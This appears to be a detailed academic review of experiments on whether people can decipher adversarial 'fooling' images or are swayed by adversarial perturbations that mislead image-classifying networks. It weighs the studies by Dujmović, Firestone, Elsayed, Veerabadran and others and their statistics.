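If people mostly narrow down the list using coarse cues, their agreement should fall sharply when every answer fits the cue. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the 48 patterned images, picked at random and then checked for any that plainly show their category. In Experiment 3b, agreement on these ten had been slightly lower than on the full set, 7.9 per cent against 10.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two groups of 100 people chose among four labels for each image, one of which was AlexNet's. For one group, the other three labels were drawn at random from the original 48. For the other group, they were labels that the researchers judged to share a visible feature with the image.

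One image shows a fluorescent orange curve, which AlexNet labels "volcano" with more than 99 per cent confidence. Suppose a participant sees only a glowing orange shape. With random foils, her choices might be "volcano", "bagel", "penguin" and "remote control". Only the volcano glows, so she picks it. With the chosen foils, her choices are "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". A lighter has a flame, a missile has a fiery exhaust and a lamp is lit, so all four answers fit what she sees. She would have to guess, and would match the network a quarter of the time. A participant who saw something specific to volcanoes, such as lava running down a slope, would still pick "volcano".

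Mean agreement was 49.8 per cent with random foils and 28.5 per cent with similar-looking ones, against a chance level of 25 per cent in both cases. The second figure is still above chance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 26 to 31 per cent. On the conversion used in the table, people went from "knowing" the answer on a third of trials to "knowing" it on about one in twenty. (An earlier conference paper, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, gives the same mean, standard deviation and test statistic for the similar-looking foils, so this is one experiment and not two.)

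AlexNet's 1,000 labels include lighter, missile and table lamp, but it assigned more than 99 per cent of the probability to "volcano". Something in the image therefore separates "volcano" from "lighter" for AlexNet, and participants made almost no use of it. Changing the foils can't show whether AlexNet also used the orange glow.

### Were the foils unfair?

Firestone's main objection to this experiment is that it comes close to "double-dipping". Dujmović and colleagues used their own human vision to judge what else each image resembled, then found that other people agreed. In their reply, they say he is entirely correct about this danger.

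Foils chosen this way can lower agreement with the network's label only if the image leaves people in some doubt. If we showed people a photograph of an erupting volcano with the same four answers, they would surely choose "volcano" nearly every time.

The objection is more serious for an image with a weak category-specific cue. Suppose the orange curve looks slightly more like lava than like a flame, but its colour is closer to a lighter's. Someone who searches 999 labels for the best competitors will find "lighter", and participants may then choose it despite the hint of lava. Agreement would fall to chance, or below, even though people could see the specific cue. So people may still see something specific to the network's category when agreement is 28.5 per cent, but whatever they see is too weak to decide between "volcano" and "lighter", a choice AlexNet makes with near certainty.

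Firestone can also fairly say that "volcano" did rather well for one label out of 1,000. On average, it did about as well as three competitors that the researchers had picked for their resemblance to the image. He and Zhou never claimed that AlexNet's label would be people's first choice among all 1,000. Dujmović and colleagues don't claim that agreement would fall to chance if people could see the full list, only that it would be much lower than with random foils.

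Firestone also disputes the choice of foils by Dujmović and colleagues, who left out categories closely related to the target, so the foils for "baseball" included "parallel bars" but not "basketball". They say that related categories, such as "acoustic guitar" as a foil for "electric guitar", would have biased the result in favour of their hypothesis. Firestone replies that hardly anyone would mistake a baseball for a basketball by eye, and suspects that the exclusion helped their case. A fairer procedure would choose the foils without looking at the fooling image, for example by asking people which categories look most alike in ordinary photographs.

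### Other images with the same label

The results may be uneven because people and AlexNet share features for some categories but not others. If so, people should agree with AlexNet about as often when shown a different fooling image for the same category. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each label, and AlexNet classified all of them with more than 99 per cent confidence. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the category. They then showed the most typical images to one new group and the least typical to another, with random foils.

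Agreement on the most typical images was far above the chance level of 25 per cent. On the least typical images it was well below chance, so people preferred a random label to the network's. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the researchers chose the images themselves, one image for "tile roof" got 75 per cent agreement and another got about 17 per cent.

Firestone replied to that earlier version that this is no surprise. He and Zhou had already said that such attacks produce some images that people can make sense of and some that they can't, and anyone who looks for the bad ones will find them. He is interested in the typical image, which can't be judged from two extremes. Dujmović and colleagues say they were asking a different question, whether agreement holds for a category or only for particular pictures.

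The experiment is informative about whether people and AlexNet use the same visual features, but it rules out less than the researchers suggest. AlexNet is equally confident when the cues that people recognise are missing, so those cues aren't necessary for its answer, and people don't share all the cues it uses. But AlexNet may have several cues for "tile roof", and people may share one of them. This would fit with the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that separate runs of their algorithm produced different kinds of image for related categories, from which they concluded that there are many ways to fool the same network for each class.

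### Digits and static

The next experiment compared patterned and static fooling images made for two networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on handwritten digits. The 198 participants chose from ten labels each time, so chance agreement was 10 per cent. Agreement averaged about 26 per cent for the ImageNet images. For the digit images, it was 13.5 per cent for patterned ones and 10.4 per cent for static ones, which was indistinguishable from guessing.

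Firestone pointed out that 13.5 per cent is reliably above chance. Dujmović and colleagues replied that participants tended to favour "0" and "1" in general. After they accounted for this, agreement was 10.2 per cent for 16 of the 20 digit images they tested, so people were evidently finding very little in these images.

The two sides also argued over an image that AlexNet calls a "lesser panda", a label that participants were reluctant to choose. Firestone suspected that they didn't know the name. ImageNet also lists the animal as "red panda", and he predicted that participants would have scored above chance with this label, because the image has a red patch in the middle. Dujmović and colleagues answered that this would prove their point, since people would then be choosing by colour. They are right, but an unfamiliar name is still a flaw in the test because it lowers agreement for a reason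 unrelated to vision.

The conference paper had tested three of these four image types. People also rated their confidence, and their ratings were far below the networks' average of 99.6 per cent. Agreement on single images ranged from 5 to 59 per cent for the patterned ImageNet images and from 3 to 53 per cent for the static ones.

An evolutionary algorithm produced all these static images. Dujmović and colleagues made new ones for AlexNet and for ResNet-18, a later convolutional network, using a gradient attack. This method starts from random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them towards a chosen label until the network is more than 99 per cent confident in it. The study had 200 participants, who in each trial saw three of the new images and five photographs of the target class, and picked the image that matched. They performed at the chance level of 33 per cent for both networks, and did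 not reliably beat chance on any single image. Zhou and Firestone's participants had beaten chance on static images, but the small "objects" in those images and the chance to eliminate other answers may have helped them.

Firestone called this the most interesting part of the paper. He accepted that it showed chance performance, but not that it showed people and networks recognise things differently.

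### Could people have seen the cue at all?

His reason is that human eyes may be too poor to see what the network detects. Dujmović and colleagues give two arguments against this. First, the same algorithm, run in the same way, produced some images that people could match to their labels and others that they could not, and there is no reason to suppose that AlexNet relied on invisibly fine detail only in the second group. Second, networks mislabel objects when someone changes the colours of a photograph or turns the object to an odd angle, and people notice these changes without changing their answer. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that networks often rely on features "that humans can see but ignore".

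Firestone agrees that poor eyesight doesn't explain the results for the patterned images. But he says neither argument deals with the static ones, and he cites work by Elsayed and colleagues, who built some properties of the primate retina into networks before attacking them. According to Firestone, the resulting adversarial images do look decipherable. Dujmović and colleagues replied only that they were pleased he liked the experiment.

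The question is therefore still open for the new static images. The attack adds many small changes to an image in which every pixel already has a random colour, and those colours could easily hide any pattern the changes form. Researchers could test this by subtracting the starting noise from the finished image, increasing the contrast of what remains, and showing people the result. If people still couldn't match it to the label, the limits of their eyesight would no longer be a good explanation.

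Even if Firestone is right about the static images, this would only remove one piece of evidence against shared features. People's failure to use a cue they can't see isn't evidence of whether they would use it if they could see it.

### Images that mislead ten networks

People may also disagree with a network because an attack has exploited a quirk of that network, which also makes networks disagree with each other. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the same ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies gave the same label to 64 per cent of the images evolved to fool one of them. The eLife reviewers asked for a comparison that accounted for such disagreement between networks.

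Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 of 10,000 evolved images, choosing ones that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way with high confidence and excluding any that plainly showed the object. They chose the similar-looking foils with guidance from 20 people, who each suggested three labels for every image. This partly answers Firestone's earlier complaint about double-dipping, because the researchers no longer relied on their own judgement alone, but the foils were still labels that people thought would fit.

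With random foils, agreement between people and networks was again well above the chance level of 25 per cent. With similar-looking foils, it was slightly but reliably below chance. Any two networks agreed on the label more than 90 per cent of the time, and people agreed with each other more than they agreed with the networks. The paper reports about 10 per cent agreement between a person and a network, which is hard to reconcile with its other statistics. The reported effect size suggests a figure nearer 22 per cent, since scores on 20 four-way guesses vary by about 10 percentage points from person to person. Both figures are far below the agreement between networks.

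In his review, Firestone says that he and Zhou expect the procedures for making adversarial images to generally produce images that people can decipher. These 20 images test that prediction better than the digits or the new static images do, because a quirk of one network can't explain why people reject a label that nearly all ten networks give.

The result depends on what counts as deciphering an image. People preferred the network's label to a random one, but not to the names of other things with a similar colour or shape. If the network's label only has to beat a random label, the prediction holds, but by that standard people can decipher an image of a red panda just by noticing a red patch. If it has to beat a sensible alternative, the results are evidence against the prediction. That evidence isn't decisive, because the researchers removed the clearest images and because of how they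 chose the alternative labels.

### What the two sides were defending

Much of the published exchange is about what Zhou and Firestone had claimed. In his review, Firestone says they concluded only that people can anticipate a network's mistakes better than researchers had usually assumed. He reports that Nguyen wrote to them after reading their paper and agreed that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement. On Dujmović and colleagues' preferred measure, agreement stayed above chance in all eight experiments, so Zhou and Firestone's modest conclusion holds.

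Dujmović and colleagues reply that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that it is possible to produce unrecognisable images, which is still true. They add that Zhou and Firestone had gone further, writing of "surprisingly universal agreement" and "deeper features". Firestone protests that he and Zhou had already suggested that people might be making educated guesses from superficial features. Dujmović and colleagues read the paper correctly on this point, because Zhou and Firestone raised that possibility as a worry about Experiment 1 and took the results of Experiment 2 as evidence against it.

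They conceded other points. They withdrew the phrase "statistically unsound", which all three reviewers had disliked, and no longer say that it is "easy" to generate images with no agreement. They also accept that some of the gap between people and networks might arise because the networks were trained on ImageNet images rather than on a lifetime of seeing.

### Failing on the same images

Later work has also tested whether people and networks misclassify the same images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people often misclassify adversarially altered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, even with enough time to look. The paper concludes that networks are closer to human performance than standard tests suggest, because those tests count errors on images that people would also misclassify.

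This is a different kind of agreement from the one Zhou and Firestone measured. A person who can no longer recognise the frog in a damaged picture has made an error on the same image as the network, but she may not have made the same error. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* insists on this distinction, calling human vulnerability to adversarial examples a "myth" and arguing that people's mistakes on hard or ambiguous pictures are not evidence of such vulnerability. To show that an attack affects people and networks in the same way, researchers would need to show that it moves people's answers towards the class the attacker chose, in pictures that are still easy to recognise.

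## Do perturbations that fool networks also shift human choices?

Two studies have tested whether such perturbations shift people's choices about ordinary photographs. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed perturbed photographs so briefly that people sometimes confused cats and dogs even in unaltered pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues later used much fainter perturbations and let people look for as long as they liked.

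Veerabadran and colleagues report four experiments on whether the perturbations affect people, but the first is the 2018 study, with the same 38 participants and pairs of categories. They acknowledge the overlap in their note on the data. So the two papers together contain one experiment with brief exposures and three with unlimited time. All seven of the 2018 researchers also worked on the later paper, so its results are not an independent check on the earlier ones.

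### One attack on ten networks

Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten convolutional networks together so that the perturbations would not exploit the quirks of a single network. They hoped that whatever misled all ten would also affect people.

They first merged some labels. ImageNet has 120 labels for breeds of dog, so they added up the probabilities of all the breeds to get one probability for "dog". If the photograph showed a cat and the target class was "dog", they looked for the altered image $X'$ that gave the highest value of

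$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\log\frac{P_k(\text{dog}\mid X')}{1-P_k(\text{dog}\mid X')}$$

where $P_k$ is the probability from network $k$. Suppose a change takes one network from 10 per cent "dog" to 90 per cent and has no effect on the other nine. That network's term rises from −2.2 to 2.2, but the average rises by only 0.44. A change that does the same to all ten networks raises the average by 4.4, so the search favours it. For the main comparison, Elsayed and colleagues also threw out any attacked image that failed to mislead all ten.

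The researchers altered a single picture of a cat to attack between one and ten networks, and thought it looked more like a dog when they attacked more networks. But they had picked a cat that already looked rather like a dog, and they did not ask participants to compare the images.

People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, and their vision gets blurrier further out. A network gets every pixel equally sharp, so a perturbation could affect it through detail that people can't see. Elsayed and colleagues therefore put a simulated retina in front of the networks, which blurred each part of the picture according to its distance from the centre. They set the amount of blur using measurements of macaque monkeys' vision and the size and distance of the participants' screen. With this blur, an attack gained nothing from detail that a person staring at the centre could not see.

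Adding a layer that imitates the retina was a sensible precaution, though it may not have mattered much. Veerabadran and colleagues used a similar layer and could not detect a reliably strong increase in the perturbations' effect on people. This is a slight problem for Firestone, who had cited the retina work when he argued that poor eyesight might explain why people fail to decipher static. But the two cases differ, because a perturbation on a photograph isn't obscured by random colours in every pixel.

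Elsayed and colleagues also tested the images on two networks outside the group of ten, one of them adversarially trained, and the attack succeeded between 57 and 89 per cent of the time. When they turned the same perturbations upside down before adding them to the photographs, the two networks' classifications changed for at most 1.5 per cent of the images.

### A sixteenth of a second

In each trial, a participant looked at a cross in the middle of a screen, where a photograph then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten high-contrast random patterns followed, for 20 milliseconds each, to interrupt further processing of the picture. The participant then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. Each session used one pair of categories: cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

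The short exposure was meant to make people commit errors, so that even a weak influence on their answers could show up. It was also meant to leave the brain little time to send signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, a kind of feedback that the ten networks lack.

Participants saw the photographs unaltered, with a perturbation towards the other category in the pair, or with that perturbation flipped upside down as a control. The perturbation changed pixel values by at most 32, an eighth of their full range. People could see it on the screen, but with enough time most of them could still easily tell what the picture showed. Flipping keeps the perturbation's strength and grain but breaks its alignment with the picture, so if people just do worse on messy pictures, they should do equally badly on the control.

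The 38 participants made more errors on the attacked pictures than on the flipped control. Veerabadran and colleagues report a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference in error rate. Many participants did more than one pair of categories, so there were 91 scores. The statistical test appears to treat these scores as independent, which may make the interval somewhat too narrow.

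People were less accurate with the attack than with the flipped control in only 61 of the 91 cases (67 per cent), and less accurate with the attack than with the unaltered photographs in 69. The difference between attack and control was clear for the pet and vegetable pairs but borderline for the spider and snake pair (p = 0.05).

People can make more errors without seeing the other category. Suppose the attack on a photograph of a dog breaks up the outline of the muzzle. A participant who can't make out the muzzle may have to guess, and half of her guesses will be "cat". With only two options, every error is a choice of the attacker's target category, whatever caused it. The flipped control doesn't rule out guessing, because the upside-down perturbation falls somewhere else and leaves the muzzle alone.

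Veerabadran and colleagues raise this problem too. They repeated the cat-versus-dog test online with 50 people and no time limit, and participants misclassified 13.5 per cent of attacked pictures and 8.9 per cent of controls. Extra time should help people correct a misleading first impression, but it can't restore detail that the perturbation has covered. The researchers therefore accept that obscured detail may explain part of the original effect.

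### An aeroplane that has to be a cat or a dog

Elsayed and colleagues addressed this better in a fourth condition. They took photographs of neither animal, such as one of an aeroplane, and perturbed them towards either "cat" or "dog", with a slightly higher limit of 40. Participants still had to press "cat" or "dog". Neither answer was right, so the perturbation could not work by hiding the right one. Half of the pictures were perturbed towards each class, so a habit of pressing "dog" when in doubt would give 50 per cent agreement with the attack.

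People chose the target class reliably more than half the time for all three pairs. The effect was largest for spider and snake and smallest for broccoli and cabbage. The paper plots these rates but doesn't state them in the text. People also answered fastest for spider and snake and slowest for broccoli and cabbage, which the researchers interpreted as greater confidence when the attack worked well. They report a correlation of −1 between effect size and response time, but it is based on only three data points.

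A conference reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper suspected that the result might arise because cats and dogs look alike at a glance. That resemblance can't explain why people's answers followed the target class, because it would make them equally unsure about an aeroplane perturbed towards "cat" and one perturbed towards "dog".

The resemblance between cats and dogs makes the result more interesting, because someone who noticed only that the aeroplane had become slightly furry could not choose between them. To beat chance, people needed a cue that favoured one animal over the other. Elsayed and colleagues had also removed photographs with obvious colour or brightness cues, such as dogs on large green lawns. An attack could still add a coarse cue of its own, though, and spiders and snakes, which gave the largest effect, differ more in overall shape than cats and dogs do.

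Elsayed and colleagues noticed a few patterns in what the attacks changed when they looked at the pictures, though they did not test these experimentally. The attacks broke up some outlines, strengthened others, altered textures, and made use of dark areas, where a small change in pixel values is easier to see. Strengthening an outline could add evidence for the target class, while breaking one up could remove evidence for the original class, so both effects may have contributed to the results of the cat and dog trials.

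The perturbations influenced people mostly when they saw the images briefly. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), the slides of a talk about the study, includes a perturbed picture of a spider that four of six people called a snake after seeing it briefly. In a later survey with no time limit, none of the 13 people who answered called it a snake. The researchers picked this picture as an illustration, so it doesn't show how large the effect is on average. They concluded that the transfer to people "mostly vanishes" when people have longer to look.

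### Two versions of the same photograph

In the three later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two differently perturbed versions of the same photograph, of a vase for example, and asked which looked more cat-like. Recognising the vase didn't help people choose, because it was in both pictures.

About 100 people took part online for each category or pair of categories. The pictures stayed on the screen until participants chose. Participants read that they should use their own perceptual judgement and that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's on the same task. Each person did 96 ordinary trials and 8 attention checks with an obvious answer, such as a choice between unaltered pictures of a cat and a dog. The task ended early for anyone who failed one check, or two in Experiment 4.

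Veerabadran and colleagues made the perturbations by attacking six networks, with size limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They designed the perturbations to keep working after the picture was shifted, resized or rotated by up to 30 degrees, because participants had different screens and sat at different distances.

The last column of the table gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of trials on which people chose the picture that the attack favoured, averaged over all four perturbation limits.

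| Experiment | Photograph | First version | Second version | Participants | Choices following the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a cat | perturbed to look more like a cat to the networks | perturbed to look less like a cat to them | 389 | 53–55% |
| 3 | something else | perturbed towards "cat" | the same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 396 | 55–57% |
| 4 | something else | perturbed towards "cat" | perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

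Besides cats, Experiments 2 and 3 used dogs, birds and bottles, and Experiment 4 used four pairs of categories, including sheep and chair. In all three experiments, people made the predicted choice reliably more than 50 per cent of the time for every category or pair.

Each design has a different weakness. The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural, because people can reasonably compare two pictures of a cat. But one perturbation might sharpen the picture while the other blurs it. A person who picks the sharper picture would then agree with the networks even if sharpness were the only feature that influenced both.

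In Experiment 3, the two perturbations are mirror images, so they have the same strength and the same mixture of coarse and fine detail. Mirroring is a stricter control than the upside-down version from 2018, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom, and some of the perturbation may still line up after mirroring. But equally strong perturbations may not be equally visible, since a texture is easier to see against clear sky than against foliage. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people did see the attacked pictures as more distorted than the mirrored ones. A participant who couldn't tell which vase was more like a cat might therefore have picked the one that looked more distorted. After a further control experiment, the researchers concluded that distortion did not drive the choices.

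Experiment 4 removes both worries, but its question is strange. It is not quite clear what it means for one picture of an omelette to be more cat-like than another, and participants may interpret the question in different ways. This probably adds noise, which would push the results towards 50 per cent and make the effect look smaller, but would not create an effect where there is none.

### Asking the opposite question

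The strength of Experiment 4 is that the same people judged the same kind of pair of pictures in two ways, choosing the more cat-like one in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others.

Suppose the omelette perturbed towards "cat" is crisper than the one perturbed towards "truck", and people choose the crisper picture 70 per cent of the time whatever the question. When the question is about cats, 70 per cent of their choices follow the attack. When it is about trucks, they still choose the crisper picture 70 per cent of the time, so only 30 per cent of their choices follow the attack. The two rates average 50 per cent, so the preference for crisp pictures cancels out.

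More generally, let $a$ be the share of people who pick the cat-perturbed picture when the question is about cats, and $b$ the share who pick it when the question is about trucks. If both questions come up equally often, the perceptual bias is

$$\frac{a + (1-b)}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

A preference that doesn't depend on the question, such as one based on sharpness, distortion or a habit of choosing the picture on the left, affects $a$ and $b$ equally and adds nothing to the bias. A bias of 6 percentage points, the middle of the range for Experiment 4, means that people chose the cat-perturbed picture 12 percentage points more often when asked about cats than when asked about trucks.

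So something in the perturbations makes people's answers depend on the category, which general damage to the picture can't easily explain. That something could still be a coarse cue, if people associate cats with soft outlines and trucks with straight ones.

The results also fit together in a way that counts against sharpness as the main explanation. Experiment 2 is the design most exposed to it, yet it gave the smallest average bias. If people were mostly choosing the crisper picture, the bias should have fallen when Experiment 4 took that cue away, but it was slightly larger. (This is only a rough comparison, since the photographs and the questions also differed.)

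Veerabadran and colleagues also checked other simple explanations for the bias. It was spread across pictures in a roughly bell-shaped distribution, as one would expect if most pictures contributed a little, so a handful of odd pictures did not seem to be responsible. People were not noticeably more sensitive to the more conspicuous perturbations. The effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data, as it should if it depended on the real match between pictures and answers.

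A version of Experiment 4 used perturbations from two other sets of networks. The biases were 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points, lower than in the original but still reliably above zero.

### Fifty-two per cent

The bias grew with the perturbation limit in all three experiments. At the lowest limit of 2, participants in Experiment 4 followed the attack on 52 per cent of trials. The average over all four limits was about 56 per cent, which implies an average of about 57 per cent across the other three if each limit had the same number of trials.

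A rate of 52 per cent is so close to chance that only a large group can reveal the effect. If the 96 trials were split equally between the limits, each participant saw 24 pairs at the lowest one. Guessing would produce an average of 12 choices in the direction of the attack, and a rate of 52 per cent would produce about 12.5. With 389 people making more than 9,000 choices in total, guessing would almost always give a rate within about one percentage point of 50 per cent. The effect at this limit was statistically reliable in all three experiments.

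Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both studies, puts the bias at this limit at "2 to 3%" in a talk called *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He also asked his audience for a show of hands on one pair of pictures, and estimated that the cat-perturbed picture got about 50 per cent more votes than the other. That would be a split of roughly 60 to 40, several times the average effect. But this was one pair that he had chosen, and people could see each other's votes.

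Networks respond far more strongly than people do. Veerabadran and colleagues gave the same kind of two-way choice to a network they had not used to make the perturbations, and it chose the option the attack favoured 85.3 per cent of the time. If people and the network had each responded to the attack on some trials and guessed on the rest, people would have responded on 4 per cent of trials and the network on about 71 per cent.

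Veerabadran and colleagues mention inattention as a minor reason for the gap, and it can't be a major one. People would have to guess on about 94 per cent of trials for inattention alone to lower 85.3 per cent to 52, and anyone who guessed that often would pass the attention checks in Experiment 4 only about one time in twenty. The researchers give more weight to differences in what people and networks learn from. People see a moving, three-dimensional world and use their vision for many tasks, while these networks had only learned to label photographs. Human vision also has many feedback connections, which the networks lack.

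Noise in human perception is another reason why the gap in performance between people and networks does not directly measure how much their features differ. A network picks the picture with the higher score, even if the two scores differ only in the fourth decimal place, and it gives the same answer every time. Human perception varies from moment to moment, so a small difference in how cat-like two pictures seem would often get lost. Two systems could therefore weigh a cue in the same way and still perform very differently on this task if one of them was noisier.

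The attack changes the network's label, but people made relatively few errors when they simply had to classify a perturbed picture, even at a limit of 16. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a perturbed vase as containing a predominant signal, from the vase, and a subordinate one, from the perturbation. They argue that people and networks are sensitive to both signals but weigh them very differently. If so, people and networks may share a feature yet disagree about almost every attacked image, because the feature that decides the network's answer has little effect on people's.

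The experiments support this modest form of sharing reasonably well. They show that people tend to pick one vase over another when the question is about cats. People choosing by texture or outline would do the same without any impression of a cat, so the results don't support the idea that an attack makes people see a cat in a vase. Elsayed and Mozer's phrase "a hint of cat" is more vivid than the data require.

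Zhou and Firestone suggested that the gibbon in the altered panda is too faint for people to see. The result at the lowest limit shows that a change of two levels can still influence people. The panda's perturbation may not, because it was even fainter and was not designed to survive changes of angle or size.

Both groups of researchers worry about manipulation. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that an attack might make a politician's photograph look slightly more cat-like, and ask whether one could also make it look more trustworthy. They did not test this. Their participants had to choose between two nearly identical pictures shown side by side, so we don't know whether the same perturbation would change anyone's opinion of a single photograph.

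### Stronger effects from other networks

Gaziv and colleagues (2023) reported much larger effects with adversarially trained networks in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. They found that small perturbations made with these networks strongly changed the category people reported, and could push it towards a category chosen in advance. People were nearly as sensitive to the perturbations as the networks themselves. Perturbations made with standard networks hardly changed people's answers.

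Gaziv and colleagues asked people what they saw, whereas the experiments with two versions of a photograph asked which one was more cat-like. Gaziv and colleagues also limited the overall size of a perturbation rather than the change to each pixel value. An attack under that kind of limit can leave most of the picture alone and concentrate its changes in a few places, where pixel values may change by far more than 16 levels. The perturbations they call "small" are therefore not measured on the same scale as those with a per-pixel limit of 2.

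It is still the most direct challenge so far to the crocodile conjecture, that no small perturbation can make people see bananas as a crocodile. Defenders of the conjecture could reply that a change that makes people report a different object is not small in the sense they meant. They would then need a measure of size that doesn't depend on whether the attack worked. Ratings of how altered an image looks might provide one. Fazlija (2025) describes more than 34,000 human ratings of real and adversarial images, but those ratings don't show which category people thought an image resembled.

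The 52 per cent figure may be low partly because standard networks rely on many features that people ignore, so only a small part of each perturbation affects people. An adversarially trained network gives up many of the cues that small perturbations can exploit. If the cues it keeps are closer to the ones people use, an attack on it will use less of the allowed perturbation on changes that affect only networks.

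## Do human choices follow a network's confidence image by image?

In the experiment where people compared two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different category, about 56 per cent of choices followed the attack. That is an average over many pictures, and very different patterns could produce it. Suppose the perturbation on one photograph of an omelette barely raises a network's score for "cat", while the perturbation on another raises it a lot. If people respond to the same cues as the network, they might follow the attack 51 per cent of the time on the first photograph and 61 per cent on the second. If they respond to something else that attacks towards "cat" happen to add, the two figures could equally be reversed, and the average would still be 56 per cent.

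A match across images is therefore better evidence of shared cues than an average shift. If the cues are shared, the images that most affect the network's confidence should also most affect people's choices. Perturbed photographs test this better than fooling images do, because AlexNet gave nearly all the fooling images more than 99 per cent confidence, which leaves hardly any variation for people's choices to follow.

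### Three small correlations

In all three of their experiments with unlimited viewing time, Veerabadran and colleagues compared people's perceptual bias on each pair of pictures with the bias of a network that they had not used to make the perturbations. Using an outside network makes sense because high scores from the attacked networks partly reflect the success of the attack.

They then calculated a rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the pairs from least to most biased, one for people and one for the network. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4. Each figure is based on 1,536 pairs of pictures, so the margin of error is about 0.05 either way and all three are clearly above zero.

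The correlations are also small. If both sets of biases are roughly bell-shaped and we pick two pairs of pictures at random, the pair with the larger effect on the network would also have the larger effect on people 54 per cent of the time in Experiment 2, 60 per cent in Experiment 3 and 56 per cent in Experiment 4, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The squared correlations show that 2, 8 and 3 per cent of the variation in one ranking goes with variation in the other.

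Even this agreement may come partly from differences in the perturbation limit. The number of pairs is consistent with 96 photographs for each of four conditions at each of four limits, so each correlation seems to pool faint perturbations with strong ones. Strong perturbations have more effect on people and presumably on the network too. This would produce a positive correlation even if, at any one limit, the photographs with the largest effect on people were completely different from those with the largest effect on the network.

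Differences between the limits could explain much of the correlation. In Experiment 4, the bias was about 2 percentage points at the lowest limit and averaged about 7 at the others. People's answers were noisy enough that a network whose bias depended only on the limit could reach a correlation of roughly 0.2, about the size of the one observed. The limit probably contributes less than that, because a network's bias also varies between photographs at the same limit. Calculating the correlation separately at each limit would show how much of it remains without the limit's effect.

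Experiment 3 gave the highest correlation, but the 0.18 correlation in Experiment 4 is easier to interpret. Experiment 4 asked opposite questions, which should largely cancel out any preference for the crisper or more distorted picture.

### How much does noise hide?

A low correlation can also result from poor measurement. In each experiment, about 390 people did 96 trials each, giving about 24 answers for each pair of pictures. If people have a 56 per cent chance of following the attack on a given pair, we should expect 13 or 14 of the 24 answers to follow it, but anything from 9 to 18 would be unremarkable. Much of the ranking of pairs by human bias is therefore due to chance, which no network can predict.

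The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two measurements' reliabilities:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_{\text{people}} \times R_{\text{network}}}}$$

Reliability $R$ is the share of the variation in a measurement that is real, in the sense that it would come back if researchers repeated the measurement with new participants. A network gives the same answer every time, so its reliability is 1. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and a reasonable approximation for rank correlations.)

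As a hypothetical example, suppose the reliability of people's biases was 0.25. With 24 answers per pair, the true biases would then typically differ from their average by about 6 percentage points, which is plausible. Dividing by the square root of the reliability, 0.5, doubles every correlation. The table also shows a more optimistic assumption about the data, a reliability of 0.5.

| Experiment | Observed correlation | Corrected, if reliability were 0.5 | Corrected, if reliability were 0.25 |
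|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The same data could therefore reflect a weak relationship or a fairly substantial one, depending on the reliability of each pair's measured bias, which has to be estimated from the data. One way to estimate it is to split the participants into two random halves, calculate each pair's bias in each half, and correlate the two sets. A correlation $r$ between the halves implies a reliability of $2r/(1+r)$ for the full group, so a reliability of 0.25 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.14 between halves. Veerabadran and colleagues have made the responses public, so anyone can calculate this. They also observed, in a later version of Experiment 4, that some pictures affected separate groups of participants, which suggests that the reliability is above zero.

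The correction increases the whole correlation, whatever its causes. If half of the 0.18 comes from mixing faint and strong perturbations, the correction inflates that half too.

### Error consistency

Researchers who compare people and networks on ordinary or damaged photographs use a different measure, called error consistency. It shows whether two observers make mistakes on the same images more often than expected from their accuracies alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced it in *Beyond accuracy*, adapting it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings.

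If observers $i$ and $j$ are right on shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the images and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Error consistency compares this with the share observed, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 images correctly, by chance both would be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68. An agreement rate of 68 per cent would therefore be no evidence that their errors are related. If 12 of the 20 errors each makes are on the same images, both are right on 72 images and both wrong on 12, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.84 and $\kappa$ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

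Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret $\kappa$ for two equally accurate observers as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if they answered independently the rest of the time. For example, $\kappa$ would be 0.5 if the network copied the person's answers on half of the images.

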